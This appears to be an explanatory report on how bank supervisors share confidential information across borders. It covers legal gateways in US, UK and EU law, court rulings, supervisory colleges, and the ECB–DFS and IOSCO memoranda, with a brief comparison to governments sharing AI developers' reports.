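# Sharing confidential regulatory information across borders: supervisory colleges, memoranda of understanding and AI developers' reports

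## Why supervisors need each other's confidential information

Bank supervisors are public authorities that license and inspect banks and order changes when a bank takes too much risk. Each supervisor works under the law of one country, but a large bank may do business in dozens. Each of the bank's supervisors therefore has only part of the information about it, so they share information that none of them may publish. Over fifty years they have built up laws, written understandings and standing groups for sharing it. Much of the common guidance comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of 45 institutions, mostly central banks and supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions.

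### One bank, three supervisors

Suppose a bank called Tarn has its head office in country A, a subsidiary in country B and a branch in country C. The subsidiary is a separate bank incorporated under B's law, and Tarn owns all or most of its shares. The branch takes deposits and makes loans in Tarn's own name. It has no legal existence apart from Tarn, so someone who deposits money there is lending to the bank in A.

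The supervisor in A, where the parent company is based, is the home supervisor and oversees the whole banking group. This is called consolidated supervision, and it covers every risk the group runs, in any of its companies or countries. The authorities in B and C are host supervisors, responsible for supervising what Tarn does in their own countries.

The Basel Committee's *Consolidated supervision* (2026), which contains the guidelines now in force, divides responsibility by type of office and type of risk. Solvency means that a bank's assets exceed its debts. The home supervisor is mainly responsible for the solvency of the branch in C, because a branch cannot be solvent if the bank it belongs to is not. Home and host supervisors share responsibility for the solvency of the subsidiary in B. The host supervisor in each country has primary responsibility for liquidity, the ability to pay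 what falls due today, because it knows the local money market. A's supervisor monitors the liquidity of the group as a whole.

Supervisors who each see only part of a group can count the same capital twice. Suppose Tarn's shareholders have put in 100 million, and Tarn spends 40 million of it on shares in its subsidiary. B's supervisor finds 40 million of capital in the subsidiary, and A's supervisor, looking only at the parent, finds 100 million. Together they count 140 million behind the group's loans, though investors have put up only 100 million. Supervisors call this double-leveraging, and nobody can detect it without seeing both companies' books.

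Each of the three supervisors lacks information that it needs. C's supervisor can inspect the branch every month and still find it in perfect order the week Tarn fails. B's supervisor can judge the subsidiary's capital and managers, but if the subsidiary counts on a standby credit line from its parent, the value of that promise depends on accounts in A. A's supervisor has the broadest view but relies largely on figures that Tarn's head office collects from its offices abroad. If a manager in B hides bad loans, head office receives a false figure and passes it on to A's supervisor.

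A's supervisor often asks the bank directly. The Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026) describes information reaching the home supervisor from the local office both through head office and through the host supervisor. Head office passes on Tarn's account of itself, to which only the host supervisor can add an outsider's judgement formed on the spot. A's supervisor may also send its own examiners to B, in which case it should give notice and explain the purpose of the visit. B's supervisor may accompany them and may ask for an undertaking that the findings will go to no third party without its consent. Alternatively, B's examiners may do the work themselves and send A's supervisor a copy of their report.

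Host supervisors also need information about the bank's local office, the home supervisor's methods and any serious trouble at head office. The guidelines don't treat the two supervisors quite equally. A host should report serious problems in the local office to the home supervisor immediately and answer its questions freely. The home supervisor must tell the host at once if it has doubts about the integrity or management of the local office or about the parent's internal controls. Its duty is weaker when the trouble is in the parent itself. It should inform hosts when the problem is likely to affect them, and the Basel Committee says hosts should be aware of it "to the extent possible". Hosts would most want early warning of this kind of trouble, but the home supervisor has the most reason to withhold it, since a host that hears of it may move to protect its own depositors first.

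### What the files contain and why they are secret

Supervisors exchange both facts, such as a bank's timetable for adopting a new rule, and opinions. The Basel Committee calls the opinions "judgemental information" and gives examination reports as an example. Opinions are usually more useful to the recipient, who could have got many of the facts from the bank, but they do more damage if they leak.

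Confidential supervisory information is a general term for what a supervisor learns or writes about a firm while overseeing it and may not publish. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, proposed a formal category of that name in August 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026), the category would include examination reports, correspondence with the bank, investigation files, internal agency memoranda, licensing and enforcement records, and testimony about supervisory activities. The confidential file on Tarn would therefore hold both what Tarn told its supervisor and what the supervisor's staff wrote to each other about Tarn.

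Confidentiality makes banks more willing to talk to their supervisors. An examiner can demand documents but depends on managers to point out which loans worry them before those loans go bad, and managers would volunteer less if they expected their words to become public. The OCC (2026) appeals to this reasoning in its proposal, describing its dealings with the banks it oversees as something that "underpins effective supervision".

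A leak can also cause the failure that the supervisor was trying to prevent. If depositors learn that examiners have doubts about Tarn, each of them does best to withdraw before the others do. Even a bank with good loans cannot repay everyone in a week, because the loans it has made will not be repaid for years. A leak can also do commercial harm, since the file may describe Tarn's pricing, risk models and plans, which a competitor could use. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the American deposit insurer, has proposed weighing eight factors when deciding whether to release such material, including trade secrets and risks to financial stability.

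Supervisors hesitate to send confidential files abroad because they lose control over who reads them. Once country B's supervisor sends its report on the subsidiary to country A, A's secrecy rules apply to the courts, legislators and journalists there.

### From Herstatt to the colleges

Until the 1970s supervisors mostly avoided the difficulty by having little to do with one another. The failure of Bankhaus Herstatt changed this. The West German supervisor withdrew the bank's licence on 26 June 1974, after it had lost heavily in currency trading. Herstatt was the country's 35th biggest bank, and Norman (2015) writes in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* that its failure "should have been a parochial affair". But the supervisor acted after German banks had closed and while those in New York were still open, so banks that had already paid Herstatt in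 Deutschmarks did not receive the dollars it owed them.

Fear led New York banks to hold back payments until they had seen money come in, and on two or three days clearing ran until one in the morning. In London, the merchant bank Schroders told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes. Other banks were losing money in places their home supervisors could not easily monitor. Lloyds Bank, for example, lost money to a rogue trader at its branch in Lugano, Switzerland. The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past* includes this episode among the events that exposed how little national supervisors coordinated.

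At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of leading industrial countries, set up what became the Basel Committee. One of its tasks was to find a way to give early warning of trouble, but no international warning system followed. Its first chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England, told an audience of bankers that such a system would have duplicated national reporting and, in many countries, conflicted with existing law (Blunden, 1977, *International co-operation in banking supervision*). A world supervisor was even less likely, because countries guard the supervision of their banks jealously. Blunden thought the political commitment needed to give it up was not "conceivable in the foreseeable future".

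That left conversation among people who knew each other. The Conversation dismisses the result as "an informal sharing of gossip". Blunden thought more highly of gossip, because early warnings often begin as an unconfirmed market report or a banker's remark in confidence, and officials pass these on more readily to colleagues they trust to treat them as unconfirmed. As evidence, he cited the 1976 collapse of a small group of banks around the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud, which supervisors in four countries handled smoothly because they had got to know each other in Basel. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the banks were small. He also admitted that some countries' laws forbade supervisors to exchange confidential information even when both sides wanted to.

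The Basel Committee's first attempt at rules, the *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), became known as the Concordat and offered guidelines for cooperation between national authorities. By the time Blunden spoke, the Committee had worked out the core of the division of responsibility that still applies to Tarn. The home supervisor is responsible for the solvency of branches, and the host is primarily responsible for their liquidity.

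The Basel Committee revised the Concordat in May 1983. The revised version, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), rests on two principles: no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision, and the supervision should be adequate. The Committee also introduced consolidated supervision, on the ground that an authority cannot be sure a bank is sound unless it can examine the bank's business worldwide. This made information-sharing more important, because a home supervisor responsible for a whole group needs files from every country in which the group works. The Committee conceded that bank secrecy laws in some of those countries might obstruct this. The Concordat consisted of non-binding recommended practices, which members undertook to work towards.

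The Basel Committee set stricter terms only after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) gave host supervisors bargaining power. Before Tarn opens a branch in C, for example, C's supervisor should check that A's supervisor is capable of supervising the whole group. Both authorities must consent to the branch, and they should agree that each may gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's country. If C's supervisor finds that any of these conditions is not met, it may restrict or refuse the branch. A country that denies foreign supervisors access to information about its banks can therefore find those banks excluded from foreign markets.

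Yet the standards did not cover how much supervisors could tell each other. The Basel Committee wrote that this would still depend largely on the case and "cannot, at this time, be usefully expressed in minimum standards". Members were to cooperate on a best-efforts basis. A law journal article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), concluded that the new rules did not significantly improve matters and left gaps that banks could use to avoid regulation. Sharing has since gained a firmer place in the Committee's Core Principles, which apply to all banks in all countries. Under Principle 13, in the 2024 text that Better Regulation reproduces, home and host supervisors share information and cooperate in supervising both the banking group and its parts.

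In response to the 2008 financial crisis, leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) met in Washington that November and called for every major cross-border financial institution to have a supervisory college, a standing group of the home and host supervisors of one banking group. The G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) set a deadline of the end of March 2009. The leaders' London declaration of April 2009 (The World and Japan Database, 2009) counted 28 colleges in place and set a June deadline for the rest. By September there were more than thirty, according to the *Overview of Progress in Implementing the London Summit Recommendations* (2009), written for the G20 by the Financial Stability Board, a new international body for monitoring the financial system. The Board also said that some colleges had too many members and that members could have exchanged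 information more effectively.

Supervisory colleges predated the leaders' summits. Supervisors of big international banks had met in looser arrangements for decades, as the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) acknowledges, and had begun to formalise them shortly before the crisis. The summits added a deadline and political weight.

### Law, memorandum and college

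If B's examiners discover the hidden bad loans in Tarn's subsidiary, A's supervisor ought to read their report. To share it, B's supervisor needs a legal gateway, a provision in law that permits an authority to disclose confidential information to a specified kind of recipient for a specified purpose. Without one, the official who sends the report may be breaking the law, however good the reason.

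Even when B's supervisor has permission to send the report, it will want to know who in A will read it, what they will use it for and whom they might tell. Authorities usually address these questions in a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of how two or more authorities intend to cooperate and protect each other's information. Most MoUs are not legally binding.

Even then, A's supervisor has to know that there is something to ask for. The college helps by bringing the same officials together often enough for them to raise a worry before it becomes a formal finding. In a draft of its *Good Practice Principles on Supervisory Colleges* (2010), the Basel Committee advised that trust and a network of relationships should underpin the formal gateways, and that the lack of a written agreement should not stop members from sharing what the law allows. Supervisors with good relations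 can therefore share information without a memorandum, but not without a legal gateway.

Drug regulators have the same problem. A factory in one country may make a medicine for patients in many others, and the regulator that inspects the factory collects findings that foreign regulators need, mixed with manufacturing secrets that the company's rivals would want. Governments now face this problem with the developers of the most advanced AI models. A handful of companies in a few countries build systems that people use across the world. When one of these companies gives a government a developer report, a non-public account of capabilities, risks and incidents, other governments may want to see it.

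## When the law lets a supervisor send confidential files abroad

Bank supervisors must generally keep confidential information secret unless a legal exception lets them share it, and these exceptions differ by country. American law leaves most of the decision to the supervisor's judgement. British law relies on lists that the Treasury draws up, and European Union law relies on a formal comparison of secrecy regimes.

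A legal gateway usually covers only one field. The banking provisions do not apply to the US Food and Drug Administration, which shares trade secrets under its own legal powers, or to authorities that hold AI companies' information under Article 78 of the EU AI Act.

### The United States

Congress passed the American provision, section 3109 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, in December 1991, five months after regulators closed BCCI. It lets the Federal Reserve Board, the OCC and the FDIC give any foreign bank regulator or supervisor information they obtain by supervising or examining banks. They may do so "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so other secrecy statutes do not prevent it.

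The agency must first decide that the disclosure is appropriate and will not prejudice the interests of the United States. It must also obtain the foreign authority's agreement to keep the information confidential, but only "to the extent necessary". The foreign authority need only promise confidentiality as far as its own law allows, and the agency doesn't have to study that law or find it as strict as American law. But the agency can refuse almost any request on the ground of national interest.

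The statute does not require the recipient to want the information for a particular purpose. The Federal Reserve added such a requirement in its own rule, reproduced by BankersOnline, which says disclosure must be appropriate "for bank supervisory or regulatory purposes". The FDIC has a parallel rule in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

The US criminal code punishes wrongful disclosure. Under section 1906 of title 18, which OpenJurist reproduces, a bank examiner who reveals borrowers' names or the collateral for their loans to outsiders without permission faces up to a year in prison. Section 1905 sets the same maximum, along with dismissal from office, for federal officials who disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information. Neither section is much use against a foreign official who leaks an American report abroad, where any punishment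 depends on local law.

In 2006 Congress also protected information that foreign supervisors send to the United States. Nobody can compel the Federal Reserve to disclose a foreign supervisor's report if the supervisor has stated in writing, and in good faith, that publication would break its own law. The report must also have arrived under an MoU or similar arrangement, or under procedures that the American agency set up. An MoU can therefore help to protect a document in an American court even if it binds neither party. The same provision exempts such reports from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

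There are two exceptions. An agency may not use the provision to withhold information from an authorised committee of Congress, or to disobey a federal court's order in a case that the United States or the agency has brought.

American examiners' own reports have weaker protection. An agency can claim a bank examination privilege against a litigant who wants them, but a court may override it. According to K&L Gates, a law firm, courts generally weigh five factors:

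- the relevance of the evidence
- whether other evidence is available
- the seriousness of the case
- the government's part in it
- the risk that disclosure will make officials less candid

A shareholder suing a bank could therefore obtain an American examiner's report but not a foreign supervisor's report from the same file.

#### Keeping legal privilege

Some of the most useful papers in a bank are its lawyers' advice and the reports of its internal investigations. Legal privilege lets the bank keep these out of court, but it normally loses the privilege if it shows them to an outsider. A bank that gave its supervisor a lawyer's memo about suspected fraud could then have to hand the memo to anyone suing it.

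Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code, a bank does not waive any privilege it has against others by submitting information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a "foreign banking authority" in the course of supervision. According to Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief*, the provision is meant to spare banks from choosing between obeying their regulator and keeping their privilege. Section 1821(t) preserves privilege when one federal agency passes the material to another.

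Privilege is less completely protected when a memo is shared across borders. Section 1828(x) covers a bank that gives its memo directly to a foreign supervisor. Section 1821(t) covers transfers between American agencies and does not list foreign supervisors among the recipients. Neither provision exactly fits a memo that the bank gives to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Reserve then sends abroad. The bank would still have a good argument in an American court that it kept its privilege, since it never chose to send the memo abroad, but a foreign court would apply its own law of privilege.

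Lists of this kind also go out of date. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the new agency to section 1828(x). According to Mondaq's *Dodd Frank Update*, the Bureau argued that Congress must have intended it to have the same authority as the older supervisors. Until Congress amended the law in 2012, banks had to decide whether to rely on that argument when giving the Bureau privileged papers.

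### The United Kingdom

The default rule in British law, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, prohibits a regulator from disclosing confidential information without the consent of whoever supplied it and, if different, of the person or firm it concerns. The main regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. The prohibition also applies to anyone who obtains the information from a regulator, directly or through others.

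Information is confidential if it relates to a person's business or other affairs and the regulator received it in carrying out its functions. It is no longer confidential once someone has lawfully made it public, or if it appears in a summary from which nobody can identify the firm. Because the definition covers only information the regulator received, a British examiner's own opinion of a bank is not confidential unless it reveals something the regulator was told, while a foreign examiner's opinion is covered once the British regulator receives it.

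Under the gateway in section 349, a disclosure is lawful if its purpose is to help someone carry out a public function and Treasury regulations permit it. Public functions include similar functions under another country's law, which is how foreign supervisors qualify. The Treasury may name or describe the recipients, require consents and restrict what recipients do with the information. It made its main regulations in 2001 and revises their lists of bodies from time to time, as in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) (Amendment) Regulations 2014*.

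The Act itself requires only that a foreign recipient perform the right kind of function, and does not require a finding that it protects confidential information well. The Treasury can add conditions, and the regulator can always refuse to disclose, because section 349 permits disclosure but does not require it.

The penalties are heavier than in the two American provisions. Anyone who discloses information in breach of section 348 faces up to two years in prison. A recipient who uses it for a purpose the regulations forbid faces up to three months. The accused has a defence if they had no reason to suspect the information was confidential and took all reasonable precautions.

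### The European Union

The EU's rules for banks are in the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, which member states write into their own law. Article 53 imposes professional secrecy on everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor, including outside auditors and experts. They may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form that does not identify individual banks, with exceptions for criminal cases and for banks that have failed.

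Later articles create separate gateways for disclosure. *Principles for the assessment of confidentiality and professional secrecy* (2022), published by the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, lists them. Within the EU, recipients include other supervisors, central banks, deposit insurers, liquidators, auditors and the authorities that combat money laundering. Each may use the information only for its own duties and must keep it secret. International bodies have a narrower gateway. The International Monetary Fund, for example, may receive aggregate or anonymised data, but its staff must go to the supervisor's premises to see anything more.

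Article 55 lets a member state's supervisor make a cooperation agreement with an authority outside the EU and exchange confidential information under it if that authority's secrecy requirements are at least equivalent to the EU's. The exchange must serve the foreign authority's supervisory tasks. If the information originated in another member state, that state's supervisor must expressly agree before it is passed on. This is an instance of originator consent.

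The directive sets no penalty for a leak. The EBA notes that Article 53 implies consequences without describing them, so officials in different member states may face different punishments for disclosing the same document.

### How the EBA tests equivalence

The EBA publishes assessments of foreign secrecy rules so that each national supervisor does not have to do the same work, such as Portugal's comparing its own rules with Peru's. It first decides which EU laws the comparison should cover, since a foreign authority may supervise banks but not payment firms. It then checks whether the foreign authority's law contains the same elements as the EU's secrecy rules.

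Under the EBA's four principles, the law should make clear what information counts as confidential and bind all staff and outside experts to secrecy, including after they leave. It should also limit the purposes for which the authority may use the information, who else may receive it and in what circumstances. The EBA also looks for offences, penalties and a means of enforcing them, preferably with evidence that enforcement has worked in past cases.

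The EBA (2025), for example, judged both British regulators equivalent in its amended guidelines of December 2025. It matched the definition of confidential information to section 348(2) and (4) of the British Act, and the duty of secrecy mainly to other parts of section 348. For limits on use, it relied on section 349 and the Treasury's regulations. For limits on disclosure, it again cited section 348 and the regulations, along with the FCA's staff handbook and the Bank of England's code of conduct. For sanctions, it cited section 352, which contains the prison terms.

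The EBA publishes the result as a row of legal references ending in the word "Equivalent". It gives no reasoning, and the table has no place for the record of enforcement that the EBA's principles call for. A reader can check that a foreign country has a secrecy law but not how well officials obey it. The entry for China's banking supervisor includes provisions of the criminal procedure, civil procedure and tax laws, but the table does not describe what those provisions let other parts of the Chinese state demand.

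Each finding applies to a specific authority rather than a whole country. The EBA's *Guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality and professional secrecy regimes* (2022) rates the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC together, and New York State's financial regulator separately. When China replaced its banking regulator with the National Financial Regulatory Administration, the EBA replaced the entry. It also replaced the entry for Serbia's central bank after Serbian banking law changed.

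A finding of equivalence lets a foreign authority be considered for a cooperation agreement or a seat in an EU supervisory college, but gives it no right to either. The EBA's guidelines expressly leave open whether either is needed. National supervisors must make every effort to follow the guidelines and must report whether they do. The EBA treats silence as non-compliance. For a college, the directive requires equivalence "in the opinion of all competent authorities", so one unconvinced member can keep a foreign supervisor out.

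The December 2025 amendments added the two British regulators, Peru's financial supervisor and AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency. They also updated the entries for China, Montenegro and Serbia. The EBA's summary describes China's supervisor as equivalent under four directives, but the table that national supervisors are supposed to consult lists only two. The amendments extend the method to the EU's law on crypto-assets, though the EBA had not yet assessed anyone under that law.

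The Banco de España, Spain's central bank, adopted the amendments in April 2026. The EBA's page for the guidelines still marks them "not yet applicable", although its table of national compliance is dated August 2026. The list can also lag behind practice. The EBA's *Bilateral cooperation and equivalence* records a memorandum with the Bank of England and the FCA from 2020, five years before either regulator appeared on the list.

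### When courts, prosecutors and parliaments ask

A foreign supervisor that trusts the recipient's staff still has to consider who could override their decision to keep information confidential. In the EU, a parliamentary inquiry is one of the more predictable cases. Under Article 59 of the Capital Requirements Directive (2013/36/EU), national law may allow a supervisor to disclose information to a parliamentary committee of inquiry or a court of auditors. The committee needs a precise mandate to investigate the supervisor, the information must be strictly necessary, and members must keep it secret. If the information came from another member state, that state's supervisor must expressly agree to the disclosure.

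The Court of Justice of the European Union has set the limits for courts and private claimants in four rulings. Three concern the secrecy article in the EU's 2004 securities markets directive, which closely resembles Article 53, and the fourth concerns Article 53 itself. Smits and Badenhoop (2019, *European Law Review*) read the 2018 rulings as a holistic approach to secrecy across financial supervision, so a bank supervisor has reason to heed all four.

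Two of the cases arose from Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that defrauded its clients and collapsed in 2005. In *Altmann* (2014), investors asked the German regulator, BaFin, for its documents on the firm. Courts had already sent some of the firm's managers to prison, and the investors argued that a business built on fraud had no secrets worth protecting. The Court held that BaFin could still refuse, because the request was not a criminal matter and the investors had not made it in civil or commercial proceedings. This is reassuring for a foreign supervisor that has sent information to BaFin, since proof of the firm's fraud does not by itself entitle the victims to see the file.

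In *Baumeister* (2018), another Phoenix investor wanted audit reports, internal papers and correspondence from BaFin's file. The Court held that the contents of a supervisory file, including letters exchanged with other authorities, are not automatically confidential. EU law requires secrecy only for information that is not public and whose disclosure would probably harm the person who supplied it, a third party or the working of the supervisory system. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the firm shows that they still matter to its commercial position. This presumption does not apply to material protected for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods and strategy.

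The Court left member states free to protect whole files, but a foreign supervisor can no longer assume that its letter is secret merely because it is in a supervisor's file. It would do well to state, when it sends the letter, what harm disclosure would cause.

Once a bank has failed, Article 53 lets a supervisor disclose confidential information "in civil or commercial proceedings". Enzo Buccioni had over €180,000 in an Italian bank that went into compulsory liquidation, and the deposit guarantee fund repaid him €100,000. He asked the Bank of Italy for documents to help him decide whether to sue for the rest, but he had not yet begun any proceedings. Italy's highest administrative court asked whether the directive prevented the Bank of Italy from disclosing the documents (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, 2018).

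The Court held in *Buccioni* that this did not matter. A claimant may obtain documents in order to sue, but must identify the intended case and give precise and consistent evidence that the documents are relevant to it. The authority and the courts then weigh the claimant's interest against secrecy for each item. Information about third parties who tried to rescue the bank stays secret. A foreign supervisor whose warnings are in a failing bank's file therefore has to allow for the possibility that depositors will read some of them.

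*UBS Europe*, decided the same day, settled the meaning of "cases covered by criminal law". Luxembourg's financial regulator had ordered a man, called DV in the judgment, to give up his posts because it no longer considered him trustworthy. The order concerned his role in Luxalpha, a fund that had invested with the American fraudster Bernard Madoff. DV sought documents that the regulator was withholding, and the Court had to reconcile professional secrecy with the rights of the defence.

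The Court held that the criminal exception covers only prosecutions and penalties under national criminal law. Removing a manager for lack of good repute is a supervisory measure, even if it resembles a punishment. DV still had the right to a defence. If a withheld document is objectively relevant to the complaints against the person, a national court must weigh the need for it against the reasons for secrecy. Someone removed partly because of a foreign supervisor's report may therefore obtain that report even without a criminal case.

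### An American finding and a European prosecutor

Suppose that Tarn's home country, A, is in the euro area, and that country C, where it has a branch, is the United States. Tarn is large enough that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises it directly. Federal Reserve examiners find that the branch has been renewing loans to an insolvent shipping company to hide the losses, and that a director at head office knew.

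The Federal Reserve decides that sharing the finding with the ECB is appropriate for supervision and will not harm American interests, and it obtains a promise of confidentiality. The finding names the borrower, and disclosing that name would normally be an offence under section 1906, but section 3109 allows it here. The EBA's equivalence test does not govern this transfer, because the information is entering the EU. The test would apply if the ECB replied with confidential information of its own, and the Federal Reserve is on the EBA's list of authorities that meet it.

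Six months later a prosecutor in A charges the director with fraud and asks the ECB for the finding. This is a criminal case under *UBS Europe*, so professional secrecy does not bar disclosure. If A's company regulator had wanted the finding in order to disqualify the director, the criminal exception would not have applied.

The exception permits the ECB to disclose the finding but does not by itself require it to. Under rules it adopted in 2016, the ECB may pass information for a criminal investigation to the national supervisor, which gives it to the prosecutor. The ECB may refuse if disclosure would interfere with its work or independence. The prosecutor cannot simply send the police to seize the documents. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that Slovenia had broken EU law when its authorities seized ECB documents at the Slovenian central bank.

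The Federal Reserve has no clear right to veto. According to the EBA's summary of the directive, the rules on express consent protect information from other EU member states, so they don't cover information from the United States. The Federal Reserve has to rely on any promise in its MoU with the ECB and on the ECB's wish to keep receiving American findings. The ECB could suggest that the prosecutor request the evidence from the US Department of Justice under legal assistance treaties, which would leave the decision with American authorities.

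If the ECB hands over the finding, the director's lawyers will probably see it and a reporter may hear it read in court. This would not necessarily breach the ECB's confidentiality commitment, because under the American statute a foreign authority need only keep information confidential "to the extent possible under applicable law", which here is European law.

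## What a memorandum of understanding commits the parties to

A memorandum of understanding sets out how one authority asks another for information, what the recipient may do with that information, and what happens when someone else wants to see it. It cannot permit officials to do anything the law does not allow. The ECB's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks under state law, sets out these terms in twelve articles.

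Much of the text follows the Basel Committee's *Essential elements of a statement of cooperation between banking supervisors* (2001), a template written after several countries asked for a model they could copy. The Committee updated the template in an annex to its 2014 principles for supervisory colleges. The ECB and the DFS went further than the template on some points and not as far on others.

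If Tarn's American branch is in New York and holds a state licence, the ECB is the home supervisor and the DFS is a host.

### Requests, refusals and warnings

The memorandum covers banks supervised by one authority that have a branch, subsidiary or other entity in the other's territory. If the ECB wants to know about the New York branch's shipping loans, it should write to a named contact at the DFS. It should describe the facts behind the request, its purpose and the supervisory task the answer would serve, and pass on anything it knows that might help the DFS find the answer. In an emergency it may telephone, as long as it confirms the request in writing within five working days.

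The Basel template specifies only that requests should normally be in writing. The fuller version helps the DFS judge whether its law allows the disclosure and discourages requests for everything on file. But the ECB has to reveal its suspicions before it learns anything, which is awkward if it worries about who in New York will hear of them.

The DFS may refuse a request on legal or public interest grounds, or because answering would interfere with an investigation or with its other work, for example when it is short of staff. It should give its reasons "to the extent practicable". These grounds are so broad that it is hard to imagine a refusal that would clearly break the memorandum. The template doesn't list grounds for refusal, but it advises supervisors to tell each other beforehand about any laws that restrict what they can share.

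Each authority may also send information without waiting for a request. Under Article 4, it "will provide" relevant information, as far as is possible and lawful, after any event that could seriously harm a cross-border bank's operations in the other's territory. Under Article 10, the two "will endeavour to inform each other immediately" of an emerging crisis, such as serious financial difficulties. So if the ECB learns that Tarn's head office is running out of money, it has promised to try to tell New York immediately. The Basel Committee's guidance on trouble in the parent bank is similarly cautious.

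Several articles cover more routine matters. The authorities tell each other when a bank applies to open an office or make an acquisition across the border, and on request they say whether the applicant obeys the law at home. They may share what whistleblowers have told them if this is necessary and proportionate. They disclose non-public fines and other sanctions only on request, and the DFS might never think to ask about them. The template is stricter because it calls for a supervisor to notify its counterpart of material penalties against a cross-border office, if possible before imposing them.

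The ECB should give at least a month's notice before visiting Tarn's New York branch, unless the matter is urgent. It names the lead inspectors and sets out the purpose, scope and dates. The DFS decides whether the ECB's inspectors work alone or alongside its own, and it may ask for the relevant findings afterwards. The template adds that a home supervisor should read the host's existing reports before deciding that it needs to visit.

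### Originator consent

The longest article concerns confidentiality. Each authority may use the information it receives only for lawful supervisory purposes, and everyone with access to it, including outside contractors, must be under a duty of professional secrecy. The recipient must obtain written consent from the authority that supplied the information before passing any of it to a third party, and the supplying authority may refuse or attach conditions. This rule, called originator consent, lets the DFS share information with the ECB without having to find out whom the ECB trusts.

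The ECB supervises banks together with national authorities, so it could not do its work if the rule were applied strictly. The memorandum therefore gives consent in advance for some recipients. The ECB may pass the DFS's information to 21 national supervisors in Europe. The DFS may pass the ECB's information to the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the FDIC. The OCC is not on the list, so the DFS would have to ask before sending it the ECB's information.

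Advance consent applies only if both the sender and the new recipient have a supervisory reason that concerns the particular bank, and the new recipient promises not to pass the information on without permission. Every month, each authority tells the other what it has disclosed in this way. National officials on the ECB's supervisory teams count as its own staff, so the ECB can show them a document without using the advance consent. A report that the DFS sends to one contact in Frankfurt may therefore reach officials in several countries. The DFS learns afterwards where its report went but cannot veto its disclosure to these recipients.

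The recipient may also disclose information without the originator's consent when a law requires it to. It should then tell the originator, as far as the law permits, who wants the information, what they could do with it and how they would protect it. If the originator objects, the recipient should take "reasonable steps to resist disclosure" where possible and appropriate, such as challenging the demand in court or warning the third party that disclosure could damage future exchanges. The Basel template provides for prompt notice and best endeavours to keep the information confidential, but does not mention a court challenge.

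These clauses would matter to the prosecutor who wants an American finding about Tarn's director. If the finding had come from the DFS, the ECB would have promised to ask the DFS before disclosing it. If the DFS refused, the ECB would be expected to withhold the document unless a law required disclosure. The memorandum thus promises an American agency part of the protection that European supervisors have by law.

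### What "not legally binding" means

Article 11 describes the whole memorandum as "a statement of intent". The memorandum creates no enforceable rights, and neither authority can hold the other liable. They settle disagreements by talking. Either can leave on 30 days' notice, but must continue to protect the information it has already received.

If the ECB ignored a request for six months, or gave a New York report to a finance ministry without asking, the DFS could complain but not sue for breach of the memorandum. An official who leaked the report might still be committing a crime, because secrecy laws apply with or without a memorandum.

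Signing a memorandum also has its own legal consequences. It helps to open the EU's gateway for sharing confidential information with outside authorities, and to bring foreign supervisors' reports under the 2006 US protection.

Supervisors have practical reasons to keep their commitments loose. An agreement between them cannot override their own countries' laws, and the Basel Committee has warned since 2001 that a "too prescriptive" statement may make it harder for them to communicate. The template suits both supervisors who prefer a document drafted by lawyers and those who prefer an informal exchange of letters.

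The parties keep these promises mostly because each needs information from the other. The DFS needs news of Tarn's head office as much as the ECB needs news of the branch. An authority that mishandles a report can expect to receive fewer, and it may not notice, because it can't tell whether a counterpart withheld a warning or had none to send. The clause about warning third parties of damage to future exchanges is based on the fear of losing reports in this way.

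A supervisor that breaks its commitments to one partner gives its other partners a reason to hesitate before sharing information with it. The Basel Committee's 2014 annex lists three criteria for a statement of cooperation: there should be enough cross-border business to justify it, each side's law should protect information about equally well, and the counterparty should be reliable, meaning able in practice to protect and share information. The Committee mentions "judicial and political credibility and regulatory track record" as things to consider. The EBA's comparison of legal texts does not cover reliability.

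However, a supervisor that cuts off a partner may lose that partner's information in return. If the DFS stopped sending reports about Tarn's branch, it would risk losing the ECB's warnings about the bank that holds New York depositors' money. Supervisors therefore probably overlook small breaches.

### One memorandum for 131 regulators

Securities regulators, which police stock markets and listed companies, also sign bilateral memoranda, but they rely mainly on a single text that any qualified regulator can join. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), their global association, created this Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding in 2002. Silvers (2021), in *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, traces the push for it to heads of state who wanted to fight terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

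The multilateral memorandum is for enforcement. A regulator investigating insider trading can ask any other signatory for bank and brokerage records, or for the name of the person who really owns a company. A new signatory has to sign only once to be connected to all the others, whereas connecting 131 regulators in pairs would take 8,515 bilateral memoranda.

Members of a large network cannot all examine each other before signing, as the ECB and the DFS could, so IOSCO examines each applicant on their behalf. According to IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024*, one of seven verification teams compares the applicant's legal powers with the memorandum's requirements. A screening group reviews the team's findings and makes a recommendation to the deciding body. The group will also look at draft legislation, so a country can find out whether a planned law would meet the requirements before its parliament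 passes it.

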